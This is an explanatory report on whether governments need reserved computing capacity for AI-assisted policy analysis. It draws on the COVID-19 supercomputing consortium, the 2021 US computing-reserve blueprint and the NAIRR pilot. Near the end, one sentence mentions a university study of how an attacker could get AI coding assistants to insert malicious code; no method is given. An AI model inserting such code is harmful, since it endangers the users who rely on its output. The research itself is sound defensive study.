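# Public and government-controlled computing as a reserve for AI-assisted policy analysis

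## What a government would need to run its own AI analysis

A government compute reserve is AI computing capacity that a government can use at short notice. The capacity might sit idle until an emergency, run other jobs until a more urgent user needs it, or exist only as a company's contractual promise. A government could use it for policy analysis, with AI systems forecasting, comparing options and criticizing draft decisions while ministers still have time to act on the results.

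Governments already spend public money on computing for AI. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey of such programs for the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls this public compute and finds that most of it serves researchers. A ministry that wants AI help with a decision will more likely buy access from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as companies do. The developer then decides how much capacity its customers get, at what price, and which models they may use. The case for a reserve depends on how much this reliance on developers would matter in a crisis.

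### Compute, tokens and weights

Compute is processing capacity for AI, usually measured in specialized chips or hours of chip time. Most of those chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which suit AI because they carry out many calculations in parallel. Davies and Vipra describe compute as a stack that includes the chips, the software that drives them (nobody can use Nvidia's GPUs without Nvidia's CUDA), and the servers, cabling and cooling of the data center around them. A government that buys chips therefore also needs the software and the data center to run them.

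AI uses compute for training and inference. In training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model, until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. A ministry with questions can leave training to others, but it may need a lot of inference. A bigger machine gives it better answers as well as more of them because, as Nagar and Eaves (2025) point out in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, extra compute at the moment of answering helps a model work through hard problems.

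Models process and produce text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI explains how chips do this. They first process the whole prompt at once, then produce the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they fetch the model's weights from memory again, which means moving 500 gigabytes for the model in Epoch's example. One fetch can serve hundreds of users at once, so operators group requests into large batches. A machine with a single user leaves most of its capacity unused.

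Long prompts also increase the computing power needed. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second in answer to 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million, a fortieth as many, in answer to 128,000-token prompts. A ministry that wants a model to go through draft legislation, impact assessments and a few hundred pages of submissions would need long prompts, and therefore more computing power for each token produced.

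Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it. The leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet; these are called closed models. Anyone may download and run an open-weight model, within the terms of its license. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, and at present they are closed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the best open-weight models have lagged the frontier by four months since January 2026. A government with enough chips of its own could therefore run a model close to the frontier of about four months earlier, without an agreement with any developer.

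### What the analysis consists of

Suppose fighting closes a shipping strait and an energy ministry has a week to decide whether to ration diesel. Its analysts would want forecasts of how long the strait will stay closed and how fast stocks will run down, updated daily as news comes in. They would also want papers on the options (rationing by price, by coupon or by sector, or waiting another two weeks), with the costs of each and the legal powers it requires. They would need to review the evidence on earlier fuel shortages, most of it in foreign languages and old government reports. Once there was a draft decision, the ministry would need people to red-team it, which means looking for weaknesses by working out how hauliers, farmers, smugglers and opposition lawyers would respond.

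Officials now do all of this with as many people as they can find that week. AI systems could do much more of it in the same week, running hundreds of variants of a forecast or testing every option against every objection. The ministry's demand for tokens would jump for that week and then fall back, which is the reason for considering a reserve.

The ministry should trust the output more on some questions than on others. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Finnveden, 2024) discusses how developers might train AI forecasters. Developers have plenty of data for training AI to predict tomorrow's news, because the answers arrive the next day. For events more than a year away, they have no record of results to train on and must rely on human judgment of what a good argument looks like. The ministry can therefore check a forecast of how long the closure will last much more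 easily than a forecast of what rationing would do to public trust over five years. A well-written option paper on public trust may be persuasive without being accurate.

### The argument for a reserve

Several parts of this argument come from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and the rest come from people who study chips and data centers. None of the writers below makes the whole argument.

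1. AI labor, meaning work by AI systems that would otherwise take skilled people's time, becomes valuable to public decisions. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), argue that good AI assistants could prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of rapidly changing situations. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), expect AI advisors that help design regulations and institutions and pick out policies to roll back.

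2. The compute behind that labor is scarce. The Washington think tank CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, documents this for 2026 in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*.

3. Developers allocate compute by their own priorities, and these may favor internal AI research just when events move fastest. Finnveden, in the same Forethought essay, can imagine two futures: in one, frontier developers keep improving their systems as forecasters and strategic analysts and share them with other key institutions, and in the other they use their AI almost exclusively for tasks such as technical research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that, as AI takes over research and development, choices about where to spend compute will increasingly settle which applications advance. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) draws the consequence for tools that help people reason: the best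 ones may go to whoever has deep pockets.

4. New capacity takes years to build. A new chip plant takes two to four years and sometimes longer, by CNAS's account. For data centers, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate the time from project approval to running chips at about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, leaving out the planning stage before construction.

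5. A government that will want capacity in an emergency must therefore secure it beforehand. MacAskill and Moorhouse supply the general form of this point: institutions, treaties and training all have long lead times, so preparation has to start before anyone is sure of needing it.

The first premise is a forecast by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who want governments to act on it. It concerns an intelligence explosion, by which they mean a period when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, so that a century's worth of technological change might arrive within a decade. Applying their argument to something much smaller, such as a diesel shortage, requires the further assumption that AI advice is also worth having in ordinary emergencies. That seems likely, but they did not set out to show it.

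The premise that developers will put research ahead of customers has the least evidence. The mechanism is plausible. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where participants started from the observation that AI systems are already an integral part of the research pipeline at leading companies. If spending chip time on research brings the next model closer, and that model is worth more than this month's subscriptions, a developer has a reason to give its customers less compute. But the published figures do not show this happening. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about half its compute on research and training in 2025 and half on serving users. Research had the larger share in 2024, so the balance moved toward customers. Finnveden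 also presents the two futures only as possibilities, without claiming that either is likelier.

A government could secure capacity beforehand by owning a machine or by signing a contract, so the conclusion does not show that it needs to own one. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments revise the rules that keep officials in sensitive posts from using the best models, reach confidentiality agreements with the major providers, and train staff, but they do not ask governments to buy chips.

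### Rationing and release decisions in 2026

In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit on AI expansion was electric power for data centers. CNAS found that by early 2026 the limit had become the supply of chips. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes roughly 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Both TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, partly because they remembered overbuilding after the pandemic. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive put demand at about three times what it could produce. Rental prices also point to a shortage. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2023, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, although computing hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages.

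Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that global demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity nearly triples every year, so even capacity five times current demand would be used up in about eighteen months. Epoch stresses that its demand figures are rough, because it had to piece them together from Google's token counts and from what a few large companies let their engineers spend.

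CNAS lists five options for a developer that runs short of computing power: tighter usage limits, higher prices, less research, smaller models, or a worse product. The limits, higher prices and worse product all affect customers. Anthropic introduced stricter limits on its Claude models at peak hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story, compared this to a power company's rolling blackouts and also reported outages. The shortage also affected the classified networks of US intelligence agencies.

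A customer that can pay for a model may still be refused access, even when computing capacity is not scarce. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, when Anthropic finished its Mythos model in April 2026, it judged the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it first shared it with only a few government agencies, banks and other firms in the United States and Britain. That decision may well have been right, but it meant that some American and British officials had access before the public, while ministries in other countries initially had none.

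The market has since loosened. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Within days, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cited brokers who described startups that had overcommitted. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic had handed back chips and SpaceX had cut its rents. Efficiency gains are also helping. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November that capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

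Chip makers expected the shortage to last into 2027 or beyond, and a few weeks of falling rental prices for compute do not mean it is over. But the falling prices weaken any argument that assumes compute will always be scarce. Chips, especially memory chips, have a long history of boom and bust. A reserve guards against a crisis that arrives during a shortage, and preparing for one costs less when the market is slack.

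### Why not simply buy access?

A government could easily afford a week of AI analysis. Some of Apple's software engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, a figure that Epoch AI uses to gauge heavy use. A hundred analysts spending at that rate for seven days would cost $210,000, a small sum for a government in an emergency. If one developer is short of capacity, a government could turn to another. Epoch AI also points out that a lot of AI compute lies outside the top developers, although the top developers' share may grow within a few years. A government could rent some of this outside compute and run an open-weight model on it.

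Hardware that a government owns becomes a smaller share of global capacity as the rest of the world keeps building, a drawback that renting avoids. Global inference capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year, so a machine that provides 1 percent of it today will provide 0.3 percent in a year and less than 0.1 percent in two.

Buying access would fail only if a problem arose that money could not fix within a week. Developers might hold every customer to a fixed limit during an emergency, such as a war or a pandemic, when all of them need the same machines at once. A developer might withhold the model for safety reasons, under orders from its own government, or because of a dispute with the customer. The material might be too secret to send to a commercial data center. Any substitute would also have to be inadequate. If an open-weight model four months behind the frontier can do the diesel analysis,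 the ministry loses very little when Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to serve it.

Of these problems, a government computer helps with crowding and secrecy. If a developer will not hand over its weights, the computer can only run an open-weight model instead. A contract for guaranteed priority, signed when demand is low, might also deal with crowding for much less money. The objection therefore holds for most ministries most of the time, and the case for a reserve rests on the rare weeks when several of these problems occur together.

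### Five tests

Public machines, company contracts and emergency plans differ in so many ways that it helps to put the same questions to each of them.

- Control of hardware: who can decide what runs on the chips? Ownership does not always settle this. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, as Epoch AI notes, and rent the rest from cloud companies, so a government that buys from them depends on a landlord as well as a tenant.

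- Rights to models: which models may the government run there, and for what purposes? Open-weight models need only a suitable license. For a closed model the developer has to agree, and it can attach conditions.

- Speed of activation: how long does it take from the request to the first useful answer? On a busy machine this turns on pre-emption, the power to stop or pause one user's jobs so that a more urgent user can run. A machine that allots its time through a twice-yearly call for proposals is no use to a ministry with a week.

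- Entitlement of policy users: do the rules let a ministry's analysts in at all? Since most public compute serves researchers, an official with an urgent question and no research project may have no standing to ask for time.

- Staff: who keeps the machine running, installs and checks the models, and knows the policy question well enough to notice a bad answer? MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start training officials now, so that they are used to AI advice before they have to rely on it.

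## The COVID-19 computing consortium and the US plan for a computing reserve

In March 2020 the United States improvised a computing reserve, the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers working on the virus free use of supercomputers and took new requests for two years. Most of the work was scientific simulation, with only a little AI. But the organizers had the same problem a ministry would have, because other people were already using the machines and those with urgent questions had no claim on them. In 2021 a White House council used the experience to plan a permanent version, the National Strategic Computing Reserve.

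### A consortium without contracts

*The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium* (Brase, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) is the organizers' account. IBM began talking to others in supercomputing on March 11, 2020. On March 17 its research director, Dario Gil, took the idea to Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer at the White House, and the president announced the consortium on March 22. The first proposal arrived on March 24 and the first project started on March 26, fifteen days after the first conversations.

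The organizers saved time by doing without contracts. Members agreed to a short statement of intent, under which they would provide machines and expertise at no cost, take part at their own risk, accept no liability to each other, and not try to influence or restrict one another. The organizers also borrowed an application system from XSEDE, a project that already handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds many university supercomputers. In NSF's *Why are supercomputers so important for COVID-19 research?*, the official in charge recalls that the XSEDE team built the consortium's portal over a weekend.

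The founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, two universities, five Energy Department laboratories, NSF and NASA. Membership later grew to 43, with public computing centers in Japan, South Korea, Britain, Switzerland and Sweden. Capacity grew from about 300 petaflops to about 600, including some 50,000 GPUs. (A petaflop is a quadrillion arithmetic operations a second.)

Those 600 petaflops were mostly the rated capacity of whole machines, and the virus researchers got only part of it. The total on the COVID-19 HPC Consortium website includes all 200 petaflops of Summit, the Oak Ridge machine that was the world's fastest when the consortium began. The center that runs Summit reported that consortium projects received 2,328,000 node-hours there in 2020 (OLCF 2021). Summit has 4,608 nodes, or linked computers, so the projects received about 6 percent of what it could deliver if every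 node ran all year.

Researchers who wanted computing time sent proposals through the portal. A panel of scientists judged how much the work might help the pandemic response, whether it was feasible, whether it needed a supercomputer, and whether the team knew how to use one. A second committee, of people from the organizations that owned the machines, then matched each approved project to a computer. According to the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, reviewers met at 11 a.m. each day, the matching committee settled allocations that afternoon, and computing could start as early as the next morning.

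The host's own paperwork came last. At Oak Ridge, this included a signed agreement with the researcher's institution and an export-control review (Tourassi, *COVID-19 Efforts at OLCF*, 2020). Brase and colleagues had expected this stage to be slow, but it typically took a day or two because staff gave these requests priority. One team at the University of Utah applied on a Sunday and had approval on Tuesday (Nextgov, *Inside the U.S.-Led COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium*, 2020). Adding a new provider took longer; Dell needed about a month to join.

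By July 1, 2020, the consortium had received 148 proposals, approved 78 and started 68. It eventually reviewed more than 200 proposals and supported about 115 projects.

### Whose work gave way

Big public supercomputers have queues, so most of these hours would otherwise have gone to other research. The clearest evidence is from Frontera, a machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC). Its director, Dan Stanzione, told The Next Platform in spring 2020 that about 30 percent of Frontera's computing was going to COVID work, including 1.5 million node-hours in April. He said the center gave that work higher priority, "so it's stretching out the queues for everybody else."

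TACC (2021) later told Frontera's users that this was time "we can't get back." With help from NSF and Dell, the center added 396 nodes to the original 8,008. Running continuously, the new nodes would take more than five months to replace the hours that COVID projects used in April 2020 alone. In insideHPC's *TACC’s Frontera HPC System Expansion for ‘Urgent Computing’* (2020), Stanzione said he also wanted the nodes so that the center could respond to later emergencies without sacrificing the basic science that Frontera was built for.

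Oak Ridge took the hours from a program that normally receives 20 percent of Summit's time for Energy Department priorities. NASA was better prepared because it already reserved part of its supercomputing for national priorities outside its own missions, and it opened that entire portion to COVID researchers. Amazon gave research teams credits for its cloud service.

Paul Dabbar, then the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, told Nextgov that operating costs, such as electricity and cooling, were "relatively minor compared to actually building the capacity." His comparison leaves out the delayed research, which is hard to value in dollars. The consortium never connected its members' machines to a common accounting system, and Brase and colleagues regret the resulting lack of usage data.

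### What the computing achieved

The consortium did more for science than for the immediate response. Its projects found candidate drugs, two of which had reached clinical trials by 2022, and produced dozens of papers and datasets. But Brase and colleagues call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed." Projects involving patients had the shortest path to practical use but were less successful. The organizers suggest this was because the groups running them had less experience with supercomputers, patient data was hard to get and came with restrictions, and the consortium had weak links to hospitals and emergency responders.

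Some projects reached officials. A team at the University of California, San Diego, forecast hospital beds, intensive-care beds and deaths for each county with a model it published on the state health department's website. Stanzione thought this kind of epidemiology had the fastest impact of anything on his machines, because people based policy decisions on it. It used thousands of node-hours, far fewer than the simulations of molecules. But many of the epidemiological models were new to large machines and needed staff support, and his support teams were probably spending more time on them than on anything else.

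More computing power would probably not have helped much with the work closest to policy. *Pandemic Informatics* (2020), a paper for the Computing Community Consortium, a group of US computer scientists, similarly treats clean, current data as a more fundamental need than computing power. It recommends having experts in software, data and system operations on call.

### The 2021 blueprint

IBM suggested a permanent reserve in Fortune (2020) nine months after the consortium started. The White House asked for public comments in December 2020 and got seven responses, including one from the consortium's executive committee. The National Science and Technology Council published the plan, *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, in October 2021.

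The Council argued for planning ahead because the consortium had come together in a week only under conditions that nobody could count on next time. NSF happened to have a working application system, and everyone felt the same urgency. The improvisation overloaded staff and put other research on hold. Without contracts, the consortium was limited to open, publishable research, which excluded proprietary drug development and would not work for cybersecurity, infrastructure protection or homeland security. The organizers had also brought in the health and emergency agencies too late. A week's delay is tolerable in a pandemic that lasts years, but the energy ministry with a week to decide on diesel rationing would have no time left.

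The Council proposed a permanent program office, costing $2 million a year, to recruit members, run the reserve and keep an application system ready. A separate federal body would approve the rules for activating the reserve and allocating computer time. Another $2 million a year would pay for a software platform linking the members' machines, so the office could assign work across them on demand.

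The office would write down in advance what would activate the reserve in each kind of foreseeable crisis and what would end the activation. It could also ask the oversight body to activate the reserve for an unforeseen crisis. The Council left the criteria to be written later. Setting them is difficult because loose criteria would repeatedly interrupt research, while strict ones might delay activation too long.

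The blueprint's most useful idea is how it would pay members, at least those with federal funding. When an agency buys a computer, the reserve would pay for some extra capacity and for running it. The owner could use the extra capacity for its own work in normal times, and in return would have to give up a much larger share of the machine in an emergency. Suppose a center plans to buy 1,000 nodes and the reserve pays for 200 more. In an emergency, the center hands over 600 of its 1,200. It breaks even if emergencies last four months a year, because 600 nodes for four months equal 200 nodes for twelve, and it gains computing time if they are shorter.

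The Council estimated the necessary extra capacity at 20 percent, based on experience with similar arrangements at federal agencies. An agency that spends $100 million a year on computers would need another $20 million, five times the cost of the office and software combined. For commercial cloud companies, the Council suggested only that the government explore ways to reimburse them.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which submitted one of the seven responses, went further and said that a member whose machine matched an identified need should not be able to opt out. The company also warned that a crisis might disrupt the reserve's own computers.

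Between emergencies, the office would also negotiate data-sharing arrangements and find secure ways to bring proprietary datasets to the machines. It would hold an exercise at least once a year, both to test the software and to help the people who run the computers get to know the hurricane modelers, epidemiologists and agency crisis managers who would need them.

### Aircraft, ships and oil

The Council modeled the reserve on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet and the US Merchant Marine, both civilian services that the military can call on in a crisis. In the air fleet, airlines commit planes by contract in return for access to the military's peacetime business. The planes carry ordinary passengers and freight until the Pentagon needs them. The Merchant Marine keeps civilian mariners as well as ships ready for wartime, and the Council used it as the model for keeping trained staff ready along with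 computers.

Scientific American's *The U.S. Needs a National Strategic Computing Reserve*, a 2021 opinion article that called the ideas "still embryonic," compared the plan to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve instead. This comparison works less well because the government can store oil it buys in a good year for use in a bad one, but it can't store unused chip time. A stockpile of idle computers would also age quickly, which is a good reason to build the reserve out of agreements covering machines already in use.

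Aircraft are easier to redirect than computers, though. A plane can switch from carrying tourists to carrying soldiers within a week, with much the same crew. A supercomputer needs the right software, user accounts, security approvals and data before a new group can use it, so agreements about the hardware alone would not achieve much.

### After the blueprint

The blueprint's next steps were to form an interagency group to study the details, hold events to explore particular emergencies, and make contact with other reserves. Seven months later, on May 1, 2022, the consortium stopped accepting requests. It advised researchers who needed more time to approach the computing centers directly or apply to existing programs, much as they would have before the pandemic.

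The National Science and Technology Council's *FY 2021–2023 Progress Report on Pioneering the Future Advanced Computing Ecosystem* (2024) describes the reserve in the past tense, saying it "was envisioned to provide a similar capability for future emergencies." The entry cites the 2021 blueprint but mentions no program office, budget or signed agreements. Elsewhere, the Council describes federal computing as still "loosely federated" and notes growing competition from private companies for GPUs. *A Call to HPC Action* (2025), a blog post from the supercomputing community, argues that the United States has no long-term plan for high-performance computing.

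The reserve therefore seems to have remained a plan at least until mid-2024. Cost may be part of the reason. Each agency would pay a fifth more for its computers every year, while the benefit would come only in rare emergencies, many of them another agency's responsibility.

### Could it serve a ministry's analysts?

Much of the reserve's design would suit AI analysis, including contracts signed in advance, written triggers, annual exercises, and extra capacity in exchange for priority, but the rules for users would not. Although the Council called the consortium's restriction to open research inadequate, it still expected users to be scientists and engineers who submit proposals, publish their results, and release data and code. An energy ministry, for example, could not publish its analysis of how smugglers would get around diesel rationing. It would need a separate category of user, approved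 beforehand and allowed to keep its work secret. The Council came close to this when it listed machine learning for "in-depth decision support" among the reserve's uses.

Work on confidential data also needs a machine approved to hold that data. A month after the consortium began, Oak Ridge was still awaiting security approval for a system that would let Summit process confidential health records, keeping them encrypted until just before use. A ministry should expect similar delays with tax records or intelligence reports unless approval is in place before the crisis.

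AI-assisted analysis also uses computers differently from simulation. A researcher running a simulation estimates the hours needed, waits in a queue, runs the job and studies the result. Analysts using an AI model ask a question, read the answer and ask another, hundreds of times a day. A scientific panel cannot review each question, and even the consortium's quick procedure, with a day or two for approval and often as long again for access, could take half of the ministry's week. The reserve would have to approve the ministry once, in advance, and then keep a model running throughout the emergency. Several departments could share the model, which would keep the chips busier.

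AI-assisted policy analysis would also need a model. The consortium's partners gave COVID researchers some software for free, including MathWorks' MATLAB, but a frontier developer would be giving up much more if it let a government install its model's weights on a shared machine. The Council counted software among the resources that members could contribute, so a model license would fit the plan, but someone would have to negotiate it early enough to work out security and permitted uses.

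Checking the answers would be harder than in 2020. Stanzione was willing to use AI to pick promising molecules, even without knowing why it picked them, because his researchers could test the choices with well-understood simulations. A ministry has no such test for a forecast of how the public will react to rationing. It would need staff who know both the subject and the model's usual mistakes. The consortium's patient projects suggest that the people closest to practical decisions may have the least experience with the computers.

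A government could also rely less on goodwill than in 2020, when companies donated computing time to a widely supported cause and much of the biggest hardware was already public. In a chip shortage like that of early 2026, an AI company that lent capacity to a government would have to turn away paying customers. A statement of intent without payment or liability would then be a weak guarantee, so the government would have to pay for priority in advance or rely on legal powers to compel supply.

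## The US National AI Research Resource

The computing reserve remained a proposal, but the United States did create a shared pool of computers for AI. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free use of federal supercomputers, company cloud services, datasets and AI models. NSF has led it as a pilot since January 2024, with help from some of the university computing centers that served the COVID-19 consortium. Federal agencies may apply, so one that suddenly needed AI capacity might well try it.

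### What is in the pool

Congress called for a study of a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2020, and a task force from government, universities and companies finished a plan in early 2023. The National Science Foundation lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and nonprofit organizations as partners. Universities and national laboratories run the federal machines, and companies run their own clouds. NAIRR itself owns no computers, but applications for all of them go through one website.

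The newest federal chips in the pool are H100s and the closely related Grace Hoppers. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists counts totaling 1,360 of these, nearly half in one machine at TACC, along with roughly 900 older A100s.

Among the companies, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its own cloud, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, offered a million hours on H100s, equivalent to running 114 chips for a year. The AI developers offered much less. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, plus up to $250,000 for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change.

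NSF reports these gifts in dollars, chip-hours and numbers of researchers, so their share of the total cannot be calculated directly. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the Nvidia, Microsoft and Voltage Park contributions would equal roughly 900 chips running continuously for two years. The federal machines have 1,360 newer chips, but they also serve other users. The companies' share of the newer chips could easily be a third or more, though a different rental price would change this estimate a lot.

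CSET, the Georgetown research center, estimated the capacity of the initial pilot at 3.77 exaflops, or about 5,000 H100s. Researchers get much less than that because most of the machines are available to NAIRR for only part of the year, and many were already nearly full with other work. Nagar and Eaves think even the full 5,000 is probably too little for American researchers.

The number of users has still grown quickly. The pilot supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in its first two years, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In September 2026, NSF put the total at over 800 research projects. One team used 134 million captioned images to train a model to recognize crop pests. Another, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, studied how an attacker could get AI coding assistants to insert malicious code.

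### How a team gets time

Dahan and colleagues describe the procedure for a full research project:

1. The team submits a proposal of up to three pages, including a calculation of the chip-hours, credits or tokens it needs. The work must have an AI component, everyone involved must work through an eligible organization in the United States, and the team must make its results openly available.
2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal. They work in roughly monthly rounds, with a soft deadline on the 15th.
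3. A committee with a representative from every provider matches the successful projects to machines. It may change the amount or the machine.
4. The team hears the outcome within three months.
5. The provider sets up the team's access, which takes one to three weeks. The team then has 12 months to use its allocation.

The wait for a decision seems to have grown since 2024. Under that year's call for proposals, which appears in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, applicants who submitted by the 15th would get a decision by the end of the month.

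Start-up projects are quicker and are meant for testing software and estimating how much computing a larger project would need. A team fills in an online form, with an optional page of explanation, and can use one machine for up to three months. The amount of computing is capped, and NAIRR Pilot (2025) promises an award within two weeks. Teachers have a separate route for courses, and some companies offer closer collaborations on their own terms.

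Full projects have no fixed upper limit, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but applicants must justify their requests. In a sample request from the presentation by Dahan and colleagues, a class of 150 students needs 3,000 GPU-hours for its final projects, about what 18 chips provide in a week. Research projects can be much larger. But if the 800 projects since January 2024 each lasted a year, about 300 would be running at any time, and even CSET's full 5,000 chips would come to only 17 per project. The true average must be well below that. NAIRR does not fund salaries, so a team needs other funding for its staff.

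### Money for coordination and money for chips

On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a $35 million award from NSF to run a NAIRR operations center for five years, with TACC as its partner. According to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026), the center will build a single national portal, coordinate the providers, and train and support users.

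NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), which invited bids for the center, bars it from spending the award on buying or operating the machines that researchers use, and from running the competitions to select new machines for the pool. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months. At $7 million a year, the award is comparable to the $4 million a year that the 2021 blueprint proposed for a program office and software, and it pays for similar work. The blueprint also proposed paying for extra hardware in return for priority in emergencies, but the NAIRR award includes no such arrangement.

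NSF pays for large computers separately. The largest current project is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility at TACC. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* puts its total cost at $457 million and requests $201 million for that year. The money comes from a construction account and is not part of the $249 million that NSF (2026) reports for its cyberinfrastructure office in fiscal 2025. TACC's director, Dan Stanzione, expects the facility to supply computing to NAIRR users.

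Because of this split, claims of a large increase for NAIRR in fiscal 2026 should be read with care. In its budget request for that year, NSF proposed continuing the pilot as a "proof of concept." Congress then rejected cuts to NSF and kept the agency near its 2025 budget of about $9 billion, according to George Mason University. A figure in the hundreds of millions probably includes the Texas facility or counts all of NSF's spending on AI. The Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026) puts that spending at $700 million a year.

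In August 2026, NSF announced a newer program of state and regional hubs. It expects states, companies and philanthropists to raise the money for computing, while NSF pays for specialists to help people use it. That would address the shortage of support staff that slowed the epidemiologists in 2020, but NSF would again rely on others for the chips.

### Could a federal agency use it for analysis?

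The pilot's rules let federal, state, local and tribal agencies apply, so the Energy Department is eligible. An analyst's project there could still be rejected, because NAIRR reviewers ask whether a project advances AI methods or applies AI to science, education and similar aims. A study of how well language models forecast fuel shortages might pass, but an urgent paper advising the energy secretary on diesel rationing probably would not, and the department could hardly promise to publish it.

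The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, could reasonably argue that it is a federal agency, and it could propose research on, for example, using AI to review thousands of contracts. A congressional office fits none of the pilot's listed categories. Its staff would have to work with a university or nonprofit that applied in its own name, and that organization would have to publish the results.

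Applying can also compromise confidentiality, because the matching committee includes the companies that provide resources, and they may learn from a proposal what an agency is studying. Applicants who ask only for government-funded machines can request that the companies not see their proposals. An agency preparing rules for AI developers would want to use that option, but it would lose access to the developers' models. Some parts of NAIRR, including a secure environment for federal statistics, handle sensitive data, but security varies by provider.

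The resource's main weakness is slow access. If setting up access takes as long for a start-up project as for a full one, a start-up project could wait three to five weeks between application and first use. A full project could wait almost four months. The energy ministry with a week to decide would have to do so before it could use the resource. The procedure also has no emergency route and no way to interrupt another team's work. Computing centers could improvise, as they did for the virus, but an agency could not rely on this.

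The agency also cannot get an allocation early and save it for a crisis, because applicants must be ready to start at once and must finish within a year. It could, however, prepare by using NAIRR for a genuine research project on AI-assisted policy analysis, in which its staff could test models, build software and learn which answers are unreliable. They would still need somewhere else to run the system during a crisis.

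A team can run open-weight models on the federal machines. Closed models are mostly available through the companies' own services, though a few run on Energy Department machines under separate agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic limit their gifts to purposes that would exclude most government analysis. Microsoft's credits are broader and include access to OpenAI models through its cloud, but Microsoft controls the service.

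The universities and companies that run the hardware also provide most of the technical staff. The operations center will add training and user support, which would help an agency new to this kind of computing. The agency would still have to judge whether an answer about diesel makes sense.

### What Congress may change

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. NSF has kept it running and is turning it into a lasting program, but, as MeriTalk noted in September, no law makes it permanent.

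Members of Congress have been trying since July 2023 to pass a law establishing the National AI Research Resource. A House committee has passed the current version, the CREATE AI Act, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a Senate version on April 29, 2026. AIP's bill tracker, *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI)* (2026), listed no further action by June. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in January 2027.

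A broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would do more for policy analysts. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included NAIRR in this discussion draft, dated June 2. Section 423 would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year of the law taking effect and open it to researchers and to executive agency employees with a "demonstrable mission-need." An energy analyst could then apply because the department needed the analysis, without presenting it as research. The agency might also be able to buy more computing than the free tier allowed, since the draft permits NAIRR to charge for it.

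Whether GAO would have access under the draft is less clear. GAO is part of the legislative branch, but federal law's general definition of an executive agency includes it, so its access would depend on how the final text defines the term. For Congress itself, the draft mentions only using NAIRR to educate officials and employees about AI, which would cover a training course for committee staff but not an analysis of a bill.

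When demand exceeds supply, NAIRR would have to give priority to projects on AI safety and security or other topics in the public interest. A fuel emergency would seem to qualify. But the section sets no deadline for decisions and gives nobody the power to interrupt work already running, so an agency at the top of the list could still wait for weeks.

### If the companies stop giving

By January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the Nvidia, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause," while Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still taking NAIRR projects. Nvidia's cloud had been the largest computing gift with a published dollar value. The chip shortage was getting worse at the time, but it is unclear whether it caused the pauses. NAIRR kept adding projects.

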